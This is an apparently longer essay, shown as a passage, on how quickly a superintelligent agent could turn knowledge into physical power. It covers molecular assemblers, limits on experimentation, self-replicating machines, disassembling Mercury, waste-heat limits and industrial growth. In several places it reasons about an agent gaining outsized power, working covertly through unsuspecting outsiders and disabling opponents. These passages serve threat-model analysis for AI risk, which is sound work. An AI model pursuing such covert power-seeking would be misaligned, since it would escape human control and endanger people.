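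In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he asked what such tools could make. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and no living thing uses them to make steel, copper or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, using conveyors and positioning arms. Smalley wasn't persuaded that a computer could make atoms react as intended just by steering them into place.

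Drexler had the better argument about fat fingers, because every cell contains ribosomes, which build precisely without controlling each atom. The sticky fingers objection is harder to dismiss. Whether a tool releases its cargo depends on the strengths of particular bonds, so the objection may hold for some tools but not others. Smalley's point about water also identifies a gap in Drexler's comparison, since the fact that ribosomes work in water doesn't show that dry machines would work with diamond. Deutsch lists assemblers among several technologies whose feasibility people have disputed mainly on intuition, and in 2003 neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle the matter.

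### The argument from ribosomes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the comparison with cells further in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with algae, which are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that copy themselves in less than a day. Each contains ribosomes, which will make almost any protein when given the instructions. Proteins can in turn make other materials, as they do in bone and wood. Algae therefore show that molecular machines can build to a program and reproduce.

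This argument firmly establishes only that machines roughly like those in cells are possible. A ribosome can only join about 20 kinds of amino acid into chains, and can't put an arbitrary atom in an arbitrary place. Cells also inherit a complete set of working machinery from their parents, so they aren't an example of building it from scratch.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that cells fall far short of what physics allows, because evolution produces poor designs. It can only modify what already exists. A giraffe's laryngeal nerve, for example, runs down the neck and back up because it follows a route that was direct in fish. Each change also usually has to be useful by itself. If an improvement needs five genes and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, which is too few for selection to favour the combination. Even a single mutation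 that improves reproduction by 3% will usually die out by chance.

They think the same cause explains why life evolved to use proteins as a material. A protein holds its shape largely through attractions at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Because these attractions are weak, a random mutation can alter a protein slightly instead of ruining it, so proteins can evolve through small changes. An engineer who could plan several changes at once could use stronger materials.

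Calculations suggest that the potential gains are large. In 1998 the researcher Rob Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell a thousandth of a millimetre across, consisting mainly of a diamond or corundum pressure tank. He calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres but assumed that it would hold gas at only 1,000. At that pressure, the cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that his exact design might well fail, but expect some other design to greatly outperform the natural cell.

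They are probably right about single abilities such as strength, speed or the storage of gas. A cargo aircraft carries far more than any bird, and a transistor switches far faster than a nerve cell. But an aircraft can't feed itself, heal a damaged wing or lay an egg. A machine that reproduced in the open would have to match cells at many jobs at once, including finding materials, repairing damage and keeping stray molecules out of its mechanism. In *Soft Machines* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones argued that some features of cells that look badly designed suit their surroundings well. At that scale, everything shakes constantly and surfaces stick together. Cells use the shaking to move molecules and the stickiness to assemble them, while stiff gears would have to resist both.

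Evolution's limits therefore make it likely that some molecular machines would be much better than cells at particular tasks. Those limits are weaker evidence that a single machine could beat cells at everything needed to live and reproduce outside a laboratory, because nobody has fully designed such a machine.

### From present tools

Whether anyone could build these machines with existing tools is a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares think the task is mostly intellectual. They propose that a superintelligence would design proteins that could handle other materials, then use these proteins to build smaller, more precise tools. Each tool would help make the next, starting with ribosomes, which biologists already know how to use.

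Experimenters have been moving single atoms for decades. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled "IBM" by dragging 35 xenon atoms across a very cold nickel surface with the tip of a microscope. In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical force alone to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put another in its place. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues wrote the symbol for silicon at room temperature by swapping atoms between a tip and a surface. These results show that atoms can be placed mechanically. However, all of them rearranged single atoms in or on a flat surface, whereas an assembler would have to build upwards, bond by bond.

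Freitas and Ralph Merkle tried to work out how to do that with diamond. From the early 2000s they led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which published detailed calculations for tools that might add carbon to a diamond surface. One tool was a small cage of carbon atoms, with two germanium atoms at its tip that held a pair of carbon atoms. The tool was meant to press the pair against the diamond until it bonded, then pull away and leave the pair behind.

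The calculations quantified Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. Pressing the carbon pair onto the diamond released about 3 electronvolts, so the pair would bond there readily. Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply, but pulling the pair back off the diamond took about 1 electronvolt less. In the first simulations, the germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind in four out of five attempts, and a silicon version failed every time. In later, more detailed simulations, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The calculations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if they touched, which would make it hard to run many of them side by side.

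The experiments didn't get far enough to show which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had publicly criticised Drexler's ideas, agreed to try mechanosynthesis on diamond in 2008. After ten months his group had only a few blurred images of the surface. Diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare, and diamond is so hard that researchers can't reshape a damaged microscope tip by pushing it gently into the sample, as they can with silicon. The group switched to silicon and flipped pairs of surface atoms back and forth by pushing them. The collaboration had planned to assemble complex structures in parallel by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet used a microscope tip to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure by picking up atoms and putting them down.

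The group's theorists had not predicted the trouble with the tip. An agent with complete knowledge of the laws might have predicted it, but only if it had thought to simulate the microscope as well as the reaction. It could also have concluded from the start that diamond was a poor choice. The slow progress is therefore strong evidence against one material and one method, but weaker evidence against assemblers in general. The project was also small, with a single experimental team.

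Other ways of building at this scale have done better, mostly by letting chemistry do the positioning:

| Year | Result | What did the positioning |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecular arm that moves a cargo molecule from one site to another | Chemical signals such as changes in acidity |
| 2022 | Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich made a rotary motor from folded DNA | Self-assembly of DNA strands |
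| 2023 | Feng Zhou and colleagues made DNA robots that can join DNA parts into copies of themselves | DNA binding, with heat and ultraviolet light |
| 2025 | Silicon Quantum Computing described an 11-qubit processor based on phosphorus atoms in silicon | A microscope tip that exposes chosen spots, where phosphorus then attaches |

The 2025 processor is probably the most useful device anyone has made by placing atoms, and it contains two small clusters of placed atoms. The DNA robots come closest to von Neumann's machine, but they repeat his simplification, because the researchers made the parts and supplied the energy. No laboratory has announced an assembler that makes its own parts from simple chemicals and uses them to build another assembler.

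Biologists have shown how much a builder gains by starting with a cell. *Small Machines*, an essay from about 2012, describes how the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium's entire genome from synthetic DNA in 2010, after more than a decade of work that cost tens of millions of dollars. The team then had to put the genome into an existing cell whose genome they had removed. In von Neumann's terms, the team made the description, but the existing cell supplied the builder and the copier. The essay describes chip-making methods as "decades away at best" from matching what a bacterium can do, and recommends reprogramming living cells instead.

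An agent with ordinary tools would have good reason to take that advice. It could order DNA, design proteins and have cells make them, all without an assembler. Moving beyond biology would be the uncertain step. Proteins that shape bone or wood rely on water and on chemistry that evolution has already tested, whereas a tool for building with diamond would have to work on a surface that cells have never handled. Unless the agent could calculate how to make such a tool work, it would have to build one, find out why it failed and build another.

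## How long experiments and first steps take

At the end of *That Alien Message*, the fast thinkers get outsiders to make their first machines for them. The outsiders never suspect anything.

The plan takes three days for the outsiders and half a billion years for the people in the simulation, so one second outside is about 1,900 years inside. The people spend a century working out how the outsiders' equivalent of proteins fold, which takes a twentieth of a second outside. Almost all of the three days must be spent on things that happen at the outsiders' pace, such as conversations, laboratory work and deliveries. The story also assumes that the first machines work without a failed prototype. A few failures, each followed by another order and another delivery, could have turned the three days into weeks, however fast the people thought.

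Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a much smaller ratio for AI in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book. Transistors switch billions of times a second, at least ten million times faster than the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural firing, an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The argument is about what physics allows on existing hardware, and they don't present it as a forecast for any particular system.

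At that speed, an AI could do about 82 years of thinking in three days. It would have to wait the equivalent of 23 years for a chemical reaction that takes 20 hours.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for the physical world and the rest goes on thinking. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and the waiting stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

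1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

As *s* grows without limit, this approaches 1/*w*. Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents.

If half the project is waiting, *w* = 0.5 and infinitely fast thinking can only double its speed, so ten years become five. If a twentieth is waiting, *w* = 0.05 and the limit is a factor of 20, so ten years become six months. With *w* = 0.05, thinking 100 times faster already speeds the project up by a factor of 16.8, and thinking 10,000 times faster raises that to 19.96. Thinking 60 billion times faster, as in the story, would add almost nothing more. An agent could finish a ten-year project in three days only if waiting took up less than a twelve-hundredth of the time.

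The formula wrongly assumes that the waiting is fixed. A better thinker can redesign the project to need less waiting, and if the redesign cuts the waiting by a factor of *q*, the limit rises to *q*/*w*. With *w* = 0.05 and *q* = 6, the limit is a factor of 120. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson gave Amdahl a different reply: people with more processors tend to take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. An agent could similarly pursue a thousand projects at once and build its plans on whichever turned out to need the least waiting.

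### Ways to wait less

An agent can spend less time waiting by choosing its experiments better, so that it needs fewer of them. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed laboratories where software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. In the median case, a reference method needed six times as many experiments as the software to reach the same result, and the ratio tended to be higher when more ingredients or settings could vary at once.

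These comparisons were usually against picking experiments at random, though, and a skilled chemist would do better than that. Many of them also replayed old data instead of running new experiments. A more recent replay gave a smaller gain. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent searched archived chemistry results for the highest-yielding conditions and found them at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

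Experiments can also run side by side. According to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), one group looking for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene could test 30 in two hours. It found a record-breaking catalyst in five weeks, and the researchers estimated that conventional methods would have taken 60 weeks. The group also built its chemists' knowledge into the software that chose the catalysts, so the estimated twelvefold gain didn't come from automation alone.

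Running tests in parallel saves time only when they don't depend on each other. Suppose a project needs 100 tests that each take a week. Run one after another, they would take nearly two years. If they are independent, a large enough laboratory can finish them in a week. But if they fall into ten rounds, each depending on the results of the last, the project takes ten weeks no matter how much equipment the agent has. For an agent with unlimited equipment, the number of rounds matters more than the number of tests.

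Smaller experiments are often quicker as well. Heat, for example, takes a hundred times longer to spread through a sample ten times thicker. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, describe an agent that predicts the result of a slow, detailed measurement from a quick, coarse one, and uses its uncertainty about the prediction to decide whether to take the detailed one. Both approaches depend on the quick test being a good guide to the slow one.

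### Luuk's simulated researchers

Luuk used a simulation to estimate how much faster research goes when the researcher is better at choosing what to test. An agent chooses from a pool of hypotheses, a share *r* of which are productive. With probability *b* it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of a productive choice is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*.

If a tenth of the hypotheses in the pool are productive, a superintelligent agent with *b* = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance of choosing a productive one, and an ordinary agent with *b* = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance. The superintelligent agent therefore makes productive choices 4.8 times as often. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio rises towards 0.9/0.1 = 9 but can't exceed it. In the simulations, the superintelligent agent was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one.

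An agent can be much faster than another and still be slow in absolute terms. In one comparison, Luuk added three useless hypotheses for every real one. The ratio measuring the superintelligent agent's advantage rose from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent wasted time on the useless hypotheses. The superintelligent agent's own time rose from 12 steps to 13.

Even a perfect chooser, with *b* = 1, needed 902 time units to make every available discovery in the physical setting, and 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk concludes that testing sets a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can reduce. But much of this result follows from the model's assumptions. Each test takes 100 units in the physical setting and 1 in the digital setting, whichever agent runs it, and agents run their tests one at a time. The perfect chooser needed only about nine tests in either setting, so the time per test accounts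 for nearly all of the gap. An agent that could run each test in a tenth of the time would have finished in about 90 units.

The limit of 9 also depends on the skill levels Luuk chose. Against an agent that picks almost entirely at random, with *b* = 0.0009, the limit is 1,000, and the measured advantage reached 82. Nobody knows what value of *b* would describe human scientists. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results in new inventions, both of which might help a superintelligence considerably.

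The finding that unavoidable delays shrink the superintelligent agent's advantage depends less on these choices. When Luuk made ten of the discoveries wait for slow official approval, that agent's advantage over the ordinary one in the digital setting fell from 8.6 to 2.8. Amdahl's argument applies here too, because an unavoidable delay slows an agent proportionally more when it wastes little time elsewhere.

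### Working at the first attempt

An agent that could design a machine correctly without testing it would avoid most of these delays. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* considers the best precedent, the electronic circuit board. An experienced engineer's new board often works the first time, because manufacturers have already tested the chips thoroughly and the engineer uses them only as specified. Molecular machinery has no comparable stock of well-understood parts. The essay also argues that the agent could not easily collect the missing data under cover of unrelated research, because the data would be specific to the machines it wanted to build.

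Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same reasoning would have ruled out solving protein folding. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence could not solve it. He had claimed only that it could do so for specially chosen proteins, which are easier to predict than natural ones. AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, later predicted natural ones. Another commenter objected that the problem was only partly solved, because nobody was close to predicting how proteins fold when they interact. The following year, AlphaFold 3 predicted many such combinations well, which makes Yudkowsky's warning about confident pessimism look stronger.

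AlphaFold depended on half a century of laboratory measurements, so it is a poor example of doing without experiments. But it shows that a system can get far more out of existing measurements than experts expected.

Small errors also add up. Suppose a design has 200 untested features, all of which must work. If the agent has a 99% chance of being right about each one, and the errors are independent, the design has a 13% chance of working. At 99.9%, the chance rises to 82%. The two sides disagree mostly about this error rate, which neither has measured.

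An agent could improve its odds by trying several designs at once. Ten designs that each had a 13% chance of working would give it about a 75% chance of at least one success, but only if they failed for different reasons. If all ten relied on the same mistaken calculation about a surface, they would probably all fail. One commenter similarly argues for backup plans and designs with generous safety margins, and adds that a machine could be built to run experiments itself. That would save the time spent reporting back to the agent, though the experiments would still take time.

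Success on the first try is most plausible for a simple machine made of familiar parts, such as a protein that sticks to a chosen target. It is least plausible for self-copying machines made of unfamiliar materials, where the essay's case for prototypes is strong. But the essay gives little indication of whether a superintelligence would need three rounds of prototypes or three hundred, which matters a great deal to an agent in a hurry. Later machines should need fewer rounds than the first, since the agent can reuse parts that already work.

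### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks what would hold back a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he means millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five factors:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
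- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them
- complexity, including chaos
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

He expects these factors to matter most at first. Over time, an intelligent system could find ways around some of them, for example by learning from cells in a dish what researchers now have to learn from live animals.

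Amodei guesses that such AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He argues that a handful of discoveries drive most of the progress, and that more talent would produce them at least ten times faster. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so different teams could work on them at the same time.

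He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. Although 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace as 100 in one, these views are consistent if some experiments have to follow one another and the whole sequence takes, say, three years. An agent doing everything it could in parallel would then have made little progress after one year and an enormous amount after four.

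Some of his readers find this too cautious and ask how anyone could be confident that a far more intelligent system couldn't shorten the sequence. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, addresses a version of this objection, that capable AI should also make it easier to choose and check ideas. He agrees that it would, but replies that no model can use a measurement that nobody has made. That is true, but an agent may not need that particular measurement. The disagreement is about how often a better thinker can replace a slow experiment with a quick one, which probably varies by field.

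Clinical trials involve especially long waits. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Instant design would have saved about two days out of eleven months. The company had to make the vaccine, check its safety, recruit 30,000 volunteers, and then wait for enough of them to catch the disease.

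Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect varies with the inverse square of the effect's size, so a drug that works half as well needs about four times as many patients. Better drugs would therefore get through trials faster, and he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic. Recruitment might speed up too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could match patients to trials by reading their medical records.

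So far there is little sign that AI has made drugs much more likely to work. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of drugs discovered with the help of AI. Between 80 and 90 per cent had passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, a higher rate than usual. About 40 per cent had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though few had got that far. An agent that ignored the law could skip the approvals, but it would still have to wait to see how a drug affected patients.

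### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Mathematics shows how fast research can go when it doesn't have to wait for physical experiments. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a function passes a certain test based on its rates of change, no two inputs give the same output. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's AI model Fable.

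The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why the counterexample was so much harder to find than to check. A general function as complicated as this one consists of three formulas with a total of 360 adjustable numbers, 120 in each. A counterexample's numbers have to satisfy about 1,300 equations, so trying examples at random would almost certainly fail. A patient student could check the answer with a pencil, by calculating one determinant and confirming that three different inputs give the same output. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents a computer-checked proof dated 20 July, the day the counterexample was announced.

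There are other cases like this one. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts of results in October 2026. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by the company's ChatGPT Pro. In another field, mathematicians keep a table of the largest known networks with a given number of links per point and a given maximum distance between points. The table has 126 entries, and people replaced records 192 times in roughly the first nine months of 2026. DeBardeleben cautions that earlier updates are incompletely recorded and that the surge itself doesn't prove AI was responsible. He also notes that when no computer has checked a proof, reviewing the result has become the slow part.

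OpenAI writes in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that mathematicians can often evaluate ideas without touching the physical world, whereas biologists have to run experiments. The company worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robotic laboratory can run experiments designed by software. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how the AI model GPT-5 looked for a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best recipe cut the cost per gram by 40%, from $698 to $422, and produced 27% more protein per litre than the previous best.

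This was a useful improvement to an existing process, but far less dramatic than settling an 87-year-old conjecture. GPT-5 is also an older model, and people helped it a good deal. They prepared and loaded the materials, bought ingredients it suggested, and improved the DNA and the cell extract used in the reactions. Before the fourth round, they gave the model internet access and a paper describing the previous record. Because several of these changes happened at once, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices.

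Each reaction took about 20 hours, so if every mixture in a round had run at the same time, six rounds would have taken five days, or less than 3% of the six months. Smith and colleagues do not break down the rest of the time, but the robots were sometimes so busy that reactions ran longer than planned, and most of the enzymes GPT-5 proposed using were not for sale. A superintelligence in the same laboratory would have faced the same queues and shortages. With more robots and its own supplies, it might have finished in a few weeks.

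The project also shows the risk of relying on small, quick tests. Most of the reactions took place in tiny wells, but proteins form better in larger tubes, probably because more oxygen gets in. The recipe that was cheapest in tubes produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre there. In the smallest wells it produced only 0.29, the lowest yield of the six finalists, so an agent that used only the quick test to choose among them would have ranked it last.

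## Growth by self-copying, and its limits in energy and heat

An agent with a working machine still needs energy to run it and a way to make many copies of it. A nineteenth-century thought experiment seems to show that anyone who knows enough could get this energy without expending any.

### Maxwell's demon and the value of a bit

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two halves of a box of gas. Maxwell's demon, as it is now known, lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One half becomes hot and the other cold, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. Under the second law of thermodynamics, no engine can keep running on heat from a gas at a single temperature. The demon seems to violate this law just by knowing how the molecules are moving.

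In 1929 Leo Szilard worked out what such knowledge is worth, using a box with only one molecule in it. The demon slides a wall into the middle of the box and finds out which half the molecule is in. It then lets the molecule push the wall towards the empty end and lift a weight, while heat flows in from outside to keep the temperature steady. One molecule in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the work as the volume doubles gives

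*W* = *kT* ln 2.

If the demon guessed at random which half held the molecule, it would attach the weight to the wrong side half the time and gain no work on average. One bit of knowledge about the molecule therefore lets the demon extract at most *kT* ln 2 of work.

At room temperature, one bit giving the position of a molecule in a Szilard engine yields about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A gigabyte of such bits would yield about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by two thousandths of a millimetre. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate of 2.4 × 10²¹ bits for all the data in the human world. If all those bits gave molecules' positions in Szilard engines, they would yield about 7 joules, enough to lift an apple seven metres.

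The demon gains no net work. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, and Charles Bennett pointed out in 1982 that a demon with a finite memory must eventually erase records to make room for new ones. Complete knowledge of physical law also wouldn't tell the demon where the molecule is, because the molecule's position is part of the system's state.

Knowledge brings power by letting an agent direct energy that is already there. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules, and that energy was in the uranium long before anyone knew how to get it out. The largest source within reach is the Sun, which gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. An agent would need an enormous number of machines to use much of it.

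### Seventy-seven doublings

Self-copying machines could reach that number from a small start. If they double in total size over a time *T* (now a doubling time, not a temperature), then after a time *t*

size = starting size × 2^(*t*/*T*).

Growing from one kilogram to half the mass of Mercury, about 1.65 × 10²³ kilograms, takes about 77 doublings. That is 77 days if the doubling time *T* is a day and 77 years if it is a year.

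The starting size affects the total time much less than *T* does. Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 tons as a reasonable upper limit for a self-copying machine, about 17 million times the 30 grams they assume. The larger machine would need 58 doublings to reach half of Mercury's mass, compared with 82 for the smaller one. Increasing *T* from a day to a year would multiply the total time by 365.

Most of the growth also comes at the end. Ten doublings before the finish, the population of machines is only about a thousandth of its final size, so someone watching could easily think the project was failing.

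### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg use this arithmetic in a plan to turn Mercury into solar collectors. Launchers on the planet throw rock into space, where factories make it into collectors that orbit the Sun. The collectors beam power back to the launchers, which use it to throw up more rock. The finished collectors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate satellites that captures much of the Sun's light.

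The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful power.
- A tenth of that power launches material, and the rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing rock, or is lost.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- It takes five years to turn a load of material into collectors and put them in orbit.

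On these assumptions Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

The five-year delay accounts for most of that time. Near Mercury, a square metre of collector would provide about 300 watts for launching. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about 9 million joules, and a square metre of collector weighs about 4 kilograms, so each square metre could launch the material for another in under three days, even if half the rock were wasted. The new collector would then take five years to start working. By a rough calculation, cutting that delay to six months would shorten the project to about five years, as long as the launchers could withstand the heat.

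### The heat objection

An online essay, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, argues that complete knowledge of physical law and unlimited tools couldn't bring great power quickly. Power that reaches Mercury and turns into heat has to leave as radiation. A perfectly black surface of area *A* at temperature *T* radiates σ*AT*⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Mercury's surface area is 7.4 × 10¹³ square metres, so to radiate the Sun's full output it would have to be about 97,000 K (kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero). The Sun's surface is about 5,800 K, and the highest known melting point, that of a carbide of tantalum and hafnium, is around 4,000 K.

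The figure of 97,000 K overstates the problem, because the plan doesn't need the Sun's full output during the digging. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the machinery did this over four years and produced only one joule of waste heat for each joule of lifting, the surface would settle at about 7,600 K, which is still hot enough to melt every launcher.

The same calculation gives the fastest safe pace. At 4,000 K the planet radiates about 10²¹ watts, so if lifting uses as much energy as is lost as waste heat, the job takes about 53 years. Radiation varies with the fourth power of temperature, so at 2,000 K the job takes 16 times as long, or about 850 years. The lower temperature is more realistic for machines that stand on the ground, since Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K. Both times exclude the roughly two decades the project needs to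 grow before heat limits it. After that, adding more collectors can't speed up the digging.

Storing the heat inside the planet would work only very briefly, because heat at the Sun's full output would warm the whole of Mercury by more than two degrees a second. Another proposal in the essay is to throw rock a few hundred metres up, where a heavy passing satellite would catch it and absorb much of the heat. Nobody knows how large the satellite would have to be to survive the impact.

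Thinner collectors are more promising. Armstrong and Sandberg got their figure of 4 kilograms per square metre by spreading half of Mercury over the whole sphere, which gives a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. They expect the real structure to be a much thinner film on a network of struts. If collectors a hundred times lighter worked, the project would need only 1% of the planet, taken from near the surface. That would cut the lifting energy by a factor of 60 and shorten the project to about 11 months at 4,000 K or 14 years at 2,000 K.

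An agent could also mine asteroids. The energy needed to lift a kilogram off a body is proportional to the square of the body's radius, so an asteroid with a hundredth of Mercury's radius requires a ten-thousandth as much. Many small bodies also have far more surface from which to radiate heat than one large body of the same total mass. But the asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, which is enough only for thin collectors, and sunlight there is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury.

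The heat objection is therefore strong against the 31-year schedule, but it hardly affects whether the collectors would bring great power. At 4,000 K, Mercury's surface would radiate about 50 million times as much power as humanity now uses. Long before Mercury grew too hot to work on, whoever owned the collectors would have far more energy than everyone on Earth uses.

### Doubling times on Earth

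An agent that wanted power within a few years would have to start on Earth, where living things show how fast self-copying can go. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite a bacterium that doubles in less than ten minutes and duckweed that doubles in less than two days. The fastest algae take a couple of hours, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, a 2026 essay by Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving. *The Industrial Explosion* gives doubling times for rats, robots and popular manufactured goods. The doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took 19 years, according to Open Philanthropy.

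| What is doubling | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* | Under 10 minutes | Under 2 hours |
| The fastest algae | About 2 hours | About 20 hours |
| Duckweed | Under 2 days | Under 3 weeks |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | About 14 months |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, when demand was high | About 2 years | About 20 years |
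| The world's robots, most recently | 6 years | 60 years |
| The world economy, 2000 to 2019 | 19 years | 190 years |

Small things tend to copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface for their weight and so can take in material more quickly. Large machines might be very slow. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list a 1980 design for a self-copying space probe that would weigh 443 tons and take 53.7 years to reproduce. (Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 years for what seems to be the same probe.)

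Algae are a poor model for an industry, though. As Binder points out, they can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances. An agent that could make algae-like machines would quickly have a great mass of them, but it would still have to turn them into something that gave it power.

### Freitas's limits on runaway replicators

The usual worry about fast, tiny self-copying machines is that they would consume everything around them. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) examines how quickly such machines could convert all living matter into copies of themselves. The limits he lists include how fast the machines can spread, their supply of energy and chemical elements, the resistance of living things, waste heat, and people's readiness to stop them.

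Waste heat limits how fast self-copying machines could grow. Freitas assumes the machines use about 100 million joules for each kilogram they convert. All the living matter on Earth has a dry mass of roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it would release about 10²³ joules. If that happened in a week, the machines would give off more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Freitas calculated that machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter, so people would notice them sooner.

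Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had few, but had several concerns. A follow-up message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, quotes the objection that Freitas gives the defenders machines that can inspect every cell on the planet, while the attackers' machines are less efficient than green plants. The attackers' efficiency matters because the time they need is proportional to the energy they use. Machines that needed only 10 million joules per kilogram could finish in two months with the same warming.

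Peter McCluskey objects that the machines wouldn't have to convert everything at once. They could cut living things into pieces small enough to disable them, and leave the work that produces most of the heat until later. This is the more serious objection for an agent that wants power, because killing or disabling opponents takes far less energy than turning them into machinery. Freitas's calculation is a good guide to how fast the biosphere could become machines, but a much weaker guide to how soon they could do great harm.

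Waste heat limits ordinary industry too. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Freitas estimates that the Earth receives about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and he uses the planet's heat balance to set a limit on the total mass of active nanorobots. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If that use doubled 13 times, the waste heat would about equal the incoming sunlight. Solar power partly avoids this limit, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but fusion and fission don't.

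### An economy that builds itself

An agent would get closer to outsized power with an industry that could make all its own machines. Such an industry would be a self-copying machine in von Neumann's sense, spread over thousands of factories. The first estimates of its growth rate were simple. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If all of that value had gone into more equipment and buildings, their capital would have doubled in about two years. *The Industrial Explosion* adjusts this for factories that run day and night, robots in place of workers, and better management by AI. It estimates a doubling time of a year or less, though one of its appendices concludes with "a few years".

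*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses more detailed figures, from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Binder adds the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, then assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder then uses a method devised by von Neumann to look for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together if they reinvest everything they make.

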